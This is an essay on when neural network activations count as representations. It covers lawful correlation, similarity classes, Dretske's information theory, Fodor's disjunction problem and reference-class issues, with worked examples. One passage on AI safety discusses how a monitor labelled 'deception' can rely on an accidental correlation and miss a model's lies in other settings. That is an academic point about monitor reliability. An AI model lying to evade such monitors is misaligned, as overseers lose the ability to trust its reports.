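# When neural activations count as representations: lawful correlation and similarity classes

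## Vehicles, contents and the two conditions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple processing elements. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between those elements, and nobody specifies what each element should do. When a trained network sorts photographs of dogs from those of trucks, researchers often say that some pattern of activity inside it represents dogs. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what AI systems do from their internal workings, relies heavily on such claims.

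Researchers mean different things by such a statement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes the loosest meaning in use, which is that an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not a coincidence. By that definition, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Philosophers usually require more. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reserves the word "representation" for internal entities that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. A pattern of activity in a network might stand for Paris or for cats in this sense, but many patterns might stand for nothing.

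Two requirements may help determine which neural activations count as representations. The first concerns how a pattern of activation relates to the world, and the second concerns how patterns group together inside the network.

### Activity as a point in a space

The processing elements are units (interpretability researchers also call them neurons), arranged in layers. In the simplest networks, a unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by the weight, or strength, of the connection carrying it, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Real layers can hold thousands of units, but three are enough to show the idea.

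If a three-unit layer responds to a photograph of a beagle with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the list (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) is the layer's activation vector for that photograph. If each unit has its own axis, like the length, width and height of a room, then every possible activation vector is a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's state space. A layer of a thousand units has a state space of a thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but distances between points work the same way.

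| Photograph | Activation vector | Distance from the beagle | Extent along *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Poodle | (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Truck | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 1.17 | −0.1 |

The last column uses a direction in state space, which is a way of moving through it, such as raising the first and third units while lowering the second. One such direction, written as an arrow of length one, is *d* = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the matching entries of a vector and *d*, then adding the products, gives how far the vector extends along *d*. For the beagle, this is 0.9 × 2/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 1.0.

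Projecting onto the direction (1, 0, 0) would give the activation of the first unit alone. The direction *d* combines all three units. Activation along *d* can still affect the next layer, because a unit there with incoming weights of 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3 would receive exactly the sums in the last column.

Language models fit the same description, but they process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a layer has a separate activation vector for each token.

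### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is the content. In the toy layer, the vehicle might be a group of activation vectors around the beagle's, and the content might be *dog*. The vectors have positions in state space but none of a dog's physical properties.

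Some theorists think that a vehicle and its content can differ even in structure. Hurley (1998) sets out the dispute in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*. Thoughts have parts that recombine, so anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Defenders of a "language of thought" explain this ability by saying that the vehicles have matching parts. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, allow that vehicles without such parts might also support it.

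Interpretability researchers more often speak of "features", a word that has caused some confusion. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that two of the field's best-known papers use it both for what represents and for what is represented. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. The same paper describes neurons recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly meant something in the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also counted curve detectors, which are parts of a network. A sentence like "the model has a dog feature" could therefore be about the model or about what is in the photographs.

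Researchers still use "feature" in different ways. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place features inside the model. For them a concept is a reusable unit of information, such as "a dog", and a feature is a geometric structure in state space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it the "feature vector". Even researchers who agree that features are inside the model can mean different things by the word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, the components of circuits, and the learned components of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from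 a few active parts. It attributes the varied usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. It is safer to use "property" for what is in the world, "vehicle" for what is in the network, and "feature" only when reporting what other people have written.

The distinction between vehicles and contents also separates two lines of research, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give examples of each in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Whether a language model represents causal facts about things, or only which words tend to occur together, is a question about contents. Whether it does so with single neurons or with directions that combine several neurons is a question about vehicles, and a researcher could answer it fully and still be wrong about the contents. The experimental paper *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large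 Language Models* (2026) uses the distinction to limit its causal claim, because transferring a state from one model to another doesn't show what the state is about, or whether it is about anything outside the models.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that these models have several kinds of vehicle, including directions and the distances between activations. Mallory also distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of the activation vectors that pass through it. The two conditions below apply to activation vectors.

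### Meaning that can be false

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished natural meaning from non-natural meaning. Smoke means fire in the natural sense. Grice's own example of natural meaning was a rash. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, so adding "but he hasn't got it" would be a contradiction. The three rings on a bus's bell that mean the bus is full have non-natural meaning, because they still mean this even if the conductor has miscounted.

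Natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Thoughts have a kind of meaning that allows for error, since a person can mistake a fox for a dog. A network's internal states must also have this kind of meaning if the network is to be wrong internally and not just in its output. Suppose a photograph of a fox produces an activation vector in the middle of the dog group. If the group means *dog*, this is misrepresentation, because the vehicle has occurred and its content is false of the situation. If the group has only natural meaning, there has been no mistake, and the fox shows that the group never meant *dog*.

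Grice explained non-natural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. This account fits human speakers but not a layer of units, which has no intentions. It also assumes that intentions have contents. The theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* try to avoid that assumption by starting from physical relations, like the one between smoke and fire, and building up to meaning that can be false.

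### The conditions stated

The two conditions are candidates for necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. A pattern that fails either one does not represent the property in question, but a pattern could meet both and still not represent it. Similarly, being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, since cats are mammals too.

Take a set *R* of activation vectors from one layer, and a property *P* that inputs or situations can have. *R* represents *P* only if:

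1. **Lawful correlation.** Being in *R* is lawfully correlated with *P*.
2. **Similarity.** The members of *R* are alike in a respect that matters to the network's operation.

For a positive correlation, the first condition requires at least that

Pr(*P* | *a* ∈ *R*) > Pr(*P* | *a* ∉ *R*),

where *a* is the layer's activation vector and the probabilities range over some set of situations, the reference class. In words, *P* is more likely when the vector falls in *R* than when it does not. "Lawfully" adds that the inequality is no accident of the sample and would persist in relevant cases that nobody has observed. Philosophers call such a correlation nomic.

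The correlation condition requires a neural state to correlate lawfully with something in the world. The similarity condition groups similar states into one repeatable type, so slightly different vectors at different times can count as the same vehicle.

In the toy layer, let *R* contain every vector that extends more than 0.5 along *d*. The vectors for the beagle and the poodle are in *R*, and the vector for the truck is not. The similarity condition holds if the next layer has something like the unit described earlier, which is active only for vectors past that mark. The three vectors aren't enough to tell whether the correlation condition holds. Every dog in the collection may have been standing on grass, and the layer may be responding to the grass. In that case, being in *R* correlates lawfully with grass and only accidentally with dogs, and the vector for a beagle on a sofa would fall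 outside *R*.

A set can also correlate with its content but fail the similarity condition. Let *R* be a list of the vectors that ten thousand dog photographs produced, wherever in state space they fell. The list may match the dogs in the collection perfectly, but the vectors may be grouped only because the researcher listed them together. Correlations are far too easy to find if any list is allowed.

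The two conditions have different origins. The correlation condition comes from the causal theories, which Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper did much to start. In 1981 Fred Dretske based a version on information, a notion taken from the mathematical theory of communication, instead of on causation alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, these theories start with some item "X" in the head and try to explain why it means what it does, so they take the vehicle as given.

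Brains and neural networks don't come with a list of the items. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, pressed this complaint and made a proposal about networks that is the main source of the similarity condition. After training, the activation vectors for inputs that a network handles correctly often form fairly distinct clusters, which Shea takes to be the vehicles. Closeness matters because nearby vectors, such as those for the beagle and the poodle, give the next layer nearly the same input. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, returned to the question of how to individuate vehicles and used the answer to argue that such networks do represent.

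Shea picks out clusters by their place in state space, without mentioning what they represent. But he also holds that this way of dividing up the network is justified only by the useful contents it lets a theorist assign, so accounts of vehicles and contents have to develop together. That is a good reason to present the two conditions as a pair, although no standard text does so.

The closest published pair of conditions to lawful correlation and similarity classes is in Freiesleben (2023), *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Freiesleben holds that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The first requirement resembles lawful correlation. The second is about use, which is a further condition unrelated to similarity. Freiesleben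 also has in mind scientific representation, the way the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's laws, rather than mental representation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that correlation alone cannot determine content, and they ask anyone who makes strong claims about what models represent to identify the vehicles first.

### Reading contents off a model

The practical interest in neural representations comes largely from AI safety, where researchers want to know what a model is doing without having to trust its output. Chalmers points out that this requires knowing the model's goals and its picture of the world, and that a list of active concepts is not nearly enough. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system representing "Kill humans" and in one representing "Don't kill humans".

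Even the list of concepts is only as reliable as its labels. A monitor might raise an alarm whenever a model's activation vector enters a set that its builders have labelled "deception". If the set correlated with deception only by accident, the monitor may have been responding to something that accompanied deception in the test data, such as a request to play a villain, and it could miss lies the model tells in other settings. If the states in the set share no property that affects the network's processing, the builders have no reason to expect the next deceptive state to fall inside it. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. Barez and colleagues make the related point that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers need a targeted intervention on the model to find out whether the detection was a false alarm.

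Labels are sometimes wrong, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates. The problem is worse in larger models, at least for correlation. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a target property grows with the size of the model.

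## Lawful correlation with a property

A lawful, or nomic, correlation also holds in unobserved cases because whatever produces it in the observed cases produces it there too. If a layer enters *R* for photographs of dogs because its weights respond to snouts, the correlation should hold for photographs taken next year.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, illustrates the difference between lawful and accidental correlation with a thermometer. Two rooms are at 72°F, and a thermometer in one reads 72. The reading carries information about the thermometer's own room, because it would not be 72 unless that room were at 72. The reading would have been the same even if the other room had been freezing. Philosophers say that a lawful correlation supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

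Counting cases does not always distinguish a lawful correlation from a coincidence. In an example from Dretske's 1981 book, all of Herman's children have measles, by coincidence. The frequency of measles among them is 100%, but the fact that Alice is Herman's child does not carry the information that she has measles. The question is about conditional probabilities, and *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* stresses that it matters how one specifies the condition. Dretske holds that a mere coincidence leaves the conditional probability unchanged, so for him probabilities are not just frequencies in a list of cases, and lawfulness is already part of them. But people who study neural networks usually estimate probabilities from frequencies in a dataset, so the correlation condition needs the word "lawfully" as well as an inequality.

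Lawful correlation does not require causation. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, points out that two events can be statistically dependent because they share a cause, without either causing the other. A state that responds to dogs' faces will also correlate with dog collars, even if the collars have no effect on it. Something can also cause a state without being lawfully correlated with it. For example, a mop photographed from an odd angle might put the layer in *R* once, although mops in general do not.

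The usual measure of statistical dependence is mutual information. For two variables *X* and *Y* it is

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ Pr(*x*, *y*) log₂ [Pr(*x*, *y*) / (Pr(*x*) Pr(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. Independent variables have a mutual information of zero, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the answer in bits.

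Mutual information differs from nomic correlation because it can also be calculated for a coincidental correlation. It also has no sign, so a state that occurs for everything except dogs has as much mutual information about dogs as a state that occurs only for dogs. Dretske objects that mutual information measures an average amount. One can average the amounts of information in two messages, that a grandmother has had a stroke and that a daughter is getting married, but not their contents.

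### From causes to laws

Stampe's 1977 theory of representation started with causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the motivation with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she helped to cause it in the right way. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph resembles both twins equally.

It is hard to say what the right way is. The lens and the light also helped to cause the photograph, and a blow to the head might cause a brain state that dogs usually cause. Stampe appealed to "fidelity conditions", such as normal weather for tree rings. A tree usually adds one ring a year but may add none in a very bad year, so twelve rings mean that a tree lived for twelve years, provided that the weather was normal. This moves the theory away from the history of one particular state and towards what causes states of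 that kind under suitable conditions, which is already close to a lawful correlation.

Dretske put probabilities in place of causes. In his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

Pr(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and Pr(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if the reading makes this certain.

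Certainty is a demanding requirement, but Dretske argues that any lower threshold causes problems. Suppose the threshold were 90%. A signal could make it 91% likely that a ball is red and 91% likely that it is large, and so carry both pieces of information, but not carry the information that it is red and large, because the probability of both together might be below 90%. Information could also be lost in copying, which would violate Dretske's "xerox principle" that if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*. With two links of 91% each, the probability of *A* given *C* can fall below the threshold. After ten links, it could be as low as 39%. Finally, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red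 balls and 6 white ones does not know from those odds alone that the ball is red.

Suppes replied in *Probability and information* that we should expect these results. Copies get worse, and a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises deserves more doubt than any one of them. No Geiger counter in a complicated experiment detects every particle without false alarms, yet it would be absurd to say the experiment conveyed no information. Suppes seems right about information in the ordinary sense. Dretske's stricter notion suits a theory of knowledge, which was his main use for it.

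Dretske answers the worry that nothing is ever certain. The spring in a meter could break, but people who use the meter assume the spring works and ask what the reading shows given that assumption. Dretske calls such background facts "channel conditions" and gives their failure a probability of zero. He admits that the choice of which facts to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. Too much freedom in that choice would make the definition empty. A researcher could attribute each of a network's mistakes to abnormal conditions and conclude that the state makes it certain that a dog is present.

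Fodor made the appeal to laws explicit. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a state "X" means *dog* only if "dogs cause 'X's" is a law. (A further requirement, asymmetric dependence, deals with other causes of "X"s, such as foxes.) The law links the properties of being a dog and being an "X", rather than particular dogs and particular states. It goes from dogs to the states they cause, whereas Dretske requires that, given the signal, there must be a dog.

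Appealing to laws can't separate properties that always go together by law. Dretske accepts that if by law nothing can be *F* without being *G*, then a signal that carries the information that something is *F* also carries the information that it is *G*. But *Information and Content* requires a theory of content to distinguish even such contents, because a person can believe one without believing the other. This is a problem for the view that lawful correlation is all there is to content. Lawful correlation could still be necessary for content, because both properties can meet a necessary condition.

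### A dog detector in two collections

Weaker accounts keep Dretske's use of probabilities but don't require certainty. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) considers the theory that a belief has a given content if and only if the belief and that content are positively correlated. The inequality in the correlation condition is equally weak.

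An example shows how much the accounts differ. Suppose a network has a state that occurs for 95% of images that show dogs and 2% of images that do not. Someone runs the network on two collections of 10,000 images each, one in which dogs are rare and one in which half the images show dogs.

| | 1% of images show dogs | 50% of images show dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog images that produce the state | 95 of 100 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
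| Other images that produce the state | 198 of 9,900 | 100 of 5,000 |
| Probability of a dog when the state occurs | 32% | 98% |
| Probability of a dog when it does not | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Mutual information | 0.05 bits | 0.79 bits |

In the first collection, most of the images that produce the state do not show dogs, because 2% of the many images without dogs is more than 95% of the few with them. Dretske's condition requires certainty, and neither 32% nor 98% meets it. By his definition, the state does not carry the information that there is a dog, even in the collection where it is almost always right.

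The weaker condition holds in both. Bayes' rule shows why:

Pr(dog | state) / Pr(dog) = Pr(state | dog) / Pr(state).

The state raises the probability that an image shows a dog whenever the state is more common among dog images than among images in general. That is true here for any proportion of dog images, as long as the collection contains both dog images and other images.

The strength of the correlation, however, depends on both the collection and the measure. Mutual information is about sixteen times as high in the balanced collection as in the one where dogs are rare. But the state multiplies the probability of a dog by 32 where dogs are rare, and by slightly less than 2 in the balanced collection.

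Eliasmith associates the two directions of probability with different perspectives. An experimenter who chooses what to show an animal finds out how often dogs produce the state, which is 95% in both collections. The animal has access only to the state, so what matters to it is the probability that a dog produced that state, which is 32% in one collection and 98% in the other. A person who monitors a network's activations without seeing its inputs is in a similar position to the animal.

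The state is positively correlated with dogs among household photographs, but a different collection of images can make the correlation negative. If half the images show dogs and the rest show wolves, and the state occurs for 96% of the wolves, then the same network's state lowers the probability that an image shows a dog from 50% to 49.7%.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any image belongs to many classes, the probabilities differ between them, and the activations alone do not show which class is right. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, treat correlation as the first of four criteria for a neural representation and observe that most experiments in systems neuroscience look for correlations between neural activity and variables such as stimuli or movements. Neuroscientists choose a reference class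 whenever they design such an experiment, for example by controlling the stimuli.

### The strongest dependence

Correlations that merely raise a probability are very common. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, note that activity in the eye's light receptors raises the probability that the day is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. All of these correlations can meet a necessary condition for representation, but a theory of what the activity represents needs a way to choose between them. Usher and Eliasmith both proposed choosing whatever the state depends on most strongly.

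Usher set out his version in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). A concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that did cause it this time. Artiga and Sebastián reduce the theory to two comparisons. A state *R*ᵢ represents *S*ᵢ if, for every rival *S*ⱼ and every other state *R*ⱼ,

Pr(*R*ᵢ | *S*ᵢ) > Pr(*R*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) and Pr(*S*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ) > Pr(*S*ᵢ | *R*ⱼ).

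The first inequality compares how reliably different things in the world produce a given state. Dogs satisfy it if they produce the state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The second compares how likely a dog is given different states. A brain might also have a state that occurs for all mammals, and dogs might happen to produce that state more reliably than other mammals do. That state still wouldn't represent dogs, because a dog is more likely given the dog state than given the mammal state. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) adds that causation is necessary.

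Eliasmith's version also requires a causal link. A neuron's content depends on which of the things causally related to its responses have the highest statistical dependence with those responses across all stimulus conditions. His example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system whose firing depends most strongly on horizontal velocity in the fly's visual field. A rapid series of flashes can create an illusion of movement and make the neuron fire. Eliasmith says that this firing still means that something is moving at a certain velocity, because the neuron's responses depend most on velocity across all conditions.

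Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories make content depend on how common things are. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose each kind of insect produces a predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and 60% of the insects around are droneflies. Then the state is more often a response to a dronefly than to a bee. They argue that it seems wrong that killing some bees could change the content of a frog's mental state.

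This is a good objection to any theory on which a state means whatever is most probable given that state, but it is weaker against Usher's inequalities. Killing bees does not change how often a bee produces the state, which is the quantity in the first inequality. It lowers the probability of a bee given each state, but if the other insects stay the same, it does not change which state makes a bee most likely. The example raises a separate difficulty for Usher because bees and droneflies tie at 60%, so his theory cannot assign the meaning *bee* to the state, however many bees there are.

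Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, describes a problem that arises even without mimics. Anything is easier to recognise in ideal conditions. Suppose that the dog state occurs for 99% of well-lit dogs and 75% of dimly lit ones. If five-sixths of the dog images are well lit, the state occurs for 95% of them overall, as in the earlier example. Well-lit dogs then have a higher probability than dogs in Usher's first inequality (99% against 95%), so the state seems to represent *dog in good light*.

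Eliasmith would reply that lighting is a stimulus condition. His hypothesis ranges over all stimulus conditions, so a candidate content cannot include one of them. Ryder thinks that such replies assume what they should explain. If the state means *dog in good light*, the light is part of its content and not just a condition for seeing dogs well. Allowing only properties that can appear in laws does not help either. Fodor was willing to count being a crumpled shirt as such a property, and Ryder asks why being gold in good light should not count as well. Eliasmith's suggestion that other sciences can be used to identify the stimulus conditions is reasonable in practice, but it means that the correlations alone do not determine content.

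### Correlations that hold only in some places

Many correlations that animals rely on are not laws in the sense Fodor needs. Suppose quail leave a certain kind of track in one wood and pheasants leave identical tracks in the next. No law of nature connects the tracks with quail, and across both woods the tracks may be a poor guide to quail. A fox that hunts only in the first wood can still rely on them. The correlation there is not a coincidence, because quail live in that wood and keep making tracks.

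Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains content in terms of biological function, calls signs like these "locally recurrent". In *Natural Signs*, she describes natural information as an affordance, something an environment offers to a particular animal or species able to use it, and presents this as a solution to the reference-class problem. The relevant class is the one the animal actually encounters. The animal has to live where the correlation holds, be able to recognise the sign and meet enough examples to learn from. What counts as a sign is therefore relative to an animal, much as what counts as food depends on an animal's digestion, but the correlation exists in the wood whether or not any fox has noticed it.

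Millikan drops Dretske's demand that signs of a given type be infallible, but on her account a particular track carries information about a quail only if a quail made it. The track must also be there for the same reason that the correlation between tracks and quail persists in the wood. If no such reason were required, a theorist could turn any coincidence into a local correlation by drawing the boundary tightly enough, for example around one corner of the wood on one afternoon.

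### What is lawful in a network with fixed weights

A fox usually learns about tracks in the same wood where it later hunts, but developers may train a neural network on one collection of data and then release it to people who give it quite different inputs.

Once the weights are fixed, a layer's activation vector is a function of the input, *a* = *f*(*x*). The same photograph produces the same vector every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. (Language models often choose their next word partly at random, but this does not affect the activations for a given piece of text.) For any one photograph, then, the probability that the layer is in *R* is either 0 or 1. The 95% in the example reflects the variety of dog photographs rather than any randomness in the network:

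Pr(*R* | dog) = Σ Pr(*x* | dog) × [*f*(*x*) ∈ *R*].

The sum runs over photographs, and the square bracket equals 1 if photograph *x* puts the layer in *R* and 0 otherwise. The weights determine the bracket's value for every possible photograph, including ones nobody will ever take. The other factor, Pr(*x* | dog), is how common photograph *x* is among photographs of dogs, which depends on the world and on whoever collected the data.

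The weights therefore fix regularities such as "any image with these pixel values puts the layer in *R*". These regularities are more dependable than most laws of nature, and they hold however the data change. They also support counterfactuals, because a researcher can alter the pixels and run the network again. In Dretske's terms, the weights are channel conditions, like the spring in the meter.

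However, these regularities connect *R* with arrays of pixels rather than with dogs. When the layer is in *R*, the input is certain to have at least one property, that of putting the layer in *R*. This property satisfies Dretske's definition as long as some inputs have it and others do not, even if the inputs that have it share nothing else. The regularities that the weights fix are lawful, but they arise too easily to show that a network represents anything outside itself.

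*R* is connected with dogs only if dogs are also connected with pixels, and the network gets that second connection from its data. Part of it is stable and doesn't depend on any particular collection of photographs, because dogs grow snouts and light travels from snouts to cameras. Part of it may come from how people gathered the photographs. Suppose *R* actually responds to grass, as it might have in the toy layer, and grass appears in 95% of the dog photographs and 2% of the others because owners took the pictures in parks. Every figure in the table would be the same as if *R* responded to snouts.

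A change in the data may or may not reveal the difference. If only the proportion of dogs changes, *R* still occurs for 95% of dog photographs and 2% of the others, but the probability of a dog given *R* changes. If the photographs themselves are different, the 95% can fall sharply. A new collection might contain equal numbers of dogs on sofas and cows in fields, with grass in 2% of the dog photographs and 60% of the cow photographs. The probability of a dog would then be 50% overall but only about 3% given *R*. The weights would be unchanged, and each of the old photographs would still produce the same activation vector. A state that responded to dogs' snouts would probably still correlate with dogs in the new collection.

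Further training on the new collection would be a more drastic change because it would alter the weights, which could break regularities that had held for every input. Usher discusses a similar case from Freedman and colleagues (2001), who found neurons that responded to cats in monkeys that had learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. In Usher's account, some of these neurons responded to long-legged animals after the task changed. Usher concludes that they had come to represent long-legged animals, because content depends on the current correlation.

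In a network with fixed weights, *R*'s correlation with dogs can disappear without any change inside the network. If content followed that correlation, *R* could stop representing dogs just because someone had taken photos on a farm. Under Usher's comparison of rivals, *R* never represented dogs in this example, because grass produces *R* every time in both collections and so beats dogs in both. But a researcher will find this out only if they include grass among the candidates.

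Mutual information estimated from one collection cannot be relied on for another with different statistics. Information theory assumes that sources are ergodic, which roughly means that a long enough sample has the same statistics as the whole source. A sample from parks does not have the same statistics as a source that later includes living rooms. Isaac (2018) suggests that violations of this assumption could help explain how misrepresentation is possible.

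Using every possible input as the reference class, in the spirit of Eliasmith's "all stimulus conditions", does not avoid the problem. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, and nearly all of them look like television static. If every form counted equally, the result would mostly describe how the network responds to static. Usher says that neuroscientists in practice use a neutral context and assume that contexts favouring one candidate or another balance out, but it is hard to say which collection of photographs would be neutral between dogs and grass.

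Millikan's approach is easier to adapt. The reference class would be the inputs the network receives in use, and a correlation would count as lawful if the same cause sustained it throughout that class. The correlation between *R* and dogs might qualify for an app that sorts photographs taken in parks, because people walk their dogs there. For a network that also has to process photographs of living rooms, the same correlation is an accident of where the first photographs came from. A researcher can check by giving the network two versions of one photograph, one with a beagle on grass and the other with the same beagle on a sofa. If only the grass version puts the layer in *R*, the correlation with dogs came from the parks.

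## Error, and why correlation alone cannot fix content

A camera overlooks a farm, and a trained network sorts its photographs. One layer of the network produces activation vectors in a set *R* for most photographs of horses and for no daylight photographs of cows. One night the camera photographs a cow, and the layer produces a vector in *R*. If *R* means *horse*, the layer has misrepresented the cow as a horse. But *R* is lawfully correlated with more than horses, and the correlations alone give no reason to call this response a mistake.

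The argument for this goes step by step:

1. A state that represents horses can occur when there is no horse, and it is then false.
2. Suppose that a state represents whatever property it is lawfully correlated with.
3. Either a state can never occur without the property it represents, or it sometimes can.
4. If it never can, it is never false, which contradicts step 1.
5. If it sometimes can, *R* may represent horses, but it is also correlated with the property of being a horse or a cow at night. The cow has that property, so nothing in the correlations makes *R* false of it.

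A theory of content must allow for error, so the supposition in step 2 must be rejected. A theory that equated content with information in Dretske's sense would fail at step 4, because Dretske requires certainty. A theory that requires only a positive correlation, like the one Sober, Shapiro and Roche consider, must address step 5.

The rival content often correlates better with *R*. Suppose the camera photographs 500 horses, 50 cows at night and 450 cows by day. The layer enters *R* for 450 of the horses, 45 of the cows at night and none of the cows by day.

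| | Horse | Horse or cow at night |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the property | 500 | 550 |
| Of these, photographs that produce *R* | 450 (90%) | 495 (90%) |
| Probability of the property given *R* | 91% | 100% |
| Mutual information with *R* | 0.55 bits | 0.74 bits |

Choosing whatever *R* depends on most strongly would therefore favour the wrong answer.

Jerry Fodor gave the disjunction problem its best-known form in 1984. It gets its name from the rival content, which joins two properties with "or". A ban on such contents would be too crude. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and before people could tell them apart, their thoughts about jade may have been about both.

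A dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might also produce a person's dog state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The image on the retina is another unwanted cause, since it comes between the dog and the state whenever the person sees a dog. A good repair would exclude all of these as well as the cow.

Landau and Keren use the problem against the claim that large AI models are coming to represent reality in the same way. The evidence for this claim is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. But two networks could both group the cow at night with the horses, and their agreement would not show whether both had made a mistake or both had a state that meant *horse or cow at night*.

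### Good light and good teachers

Stampe's appeal to normal conditions seems to exclude cows from the content of *R*. If only causes that operate in good light can fix that content, cows cannot, because no cow puts the layer in *R* by day.

Fodor replied by asking why the daytime meaning should still apply at night. Since *R* is a sign of horses by day but of horses or cows by night, someone could conclude that it means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* by night, in which case applying it to a cow at night is no mistake. A defender of normal conditions has to explain, without mentioning what *R* means, why daylight fixes the content for both day and night. The difficulty is serious because most mistakes happen in bad conditions. "Normal" cannot just mean "usual" either, since a farmer might have installed the camera to watch the field after dark.

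In his 1981 book, Dretske appealed to learning instead. A teacher shows the learner horses and other animals in good conditions and corrects mistakes until the learner's state has acquired the function of responding to horses. Once the learning period ends, any occurrence of the state without a horse is false, including the one caused by the cow at night.

Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. Children go on using words both correctly and incorrectly for years. This objection is weaker for networks, because training ends when the developers stop changing the weights.

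His other objection applies to networks as much as to children. Suppose the learner had seen the cow at night just before the lessons ended. The state would have occurred then too, so we could equally say that the learner had learned *horse or cow at night*. A researcher can run this experiment on a network by saving the weights shortly before training ends and testing them on the photograph of the cow.

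Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the mistake, but this makes the content of the learner's state depend on what the teacher meant to teach, and the teacher's intentions already have content. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a related complaint about the learning period, arguing that a system can acquire the function of responding to something only if it already has the right organisation. Relying on teachers' intentions is a problem for Dretske because he wanted to explain where meaning comes from, though not for someone who only wants to know what a network represents and can take human meanings for granted.

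### Which law depends on which

Fodor's own solution compares laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state "X" means *horse* if

1. it is a law that horses cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because horses do, and horses do not cause "X"s only because the other thing does;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

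The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but that history does not make salivation mean *food*.

The theory seems to give the right result for the cow. If horses stopped causing the state, cows at night would stop causing it too, because they cause it only when mistaken for horses. If the farmer put up a floodlight, cows would stop causing the state but horses would not. Cows causing the state depends on horses causing it, but not the reverse, so the state means *horse*.

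To say that the cows are "mistaken for horses" is to assume that the state already means *horse*, and Fodor needs a reason for the dependence that does not mention meaning. In the network, the obvious physical reason is that a cow in the dark has roughly the outline of a horse, and the weights respond to that outline. But then the dependence may not hold, because if horses changed shape, they would no longer put the layer in *R*, while cows in the dark still would, since they would still have roughly the old horse outline.

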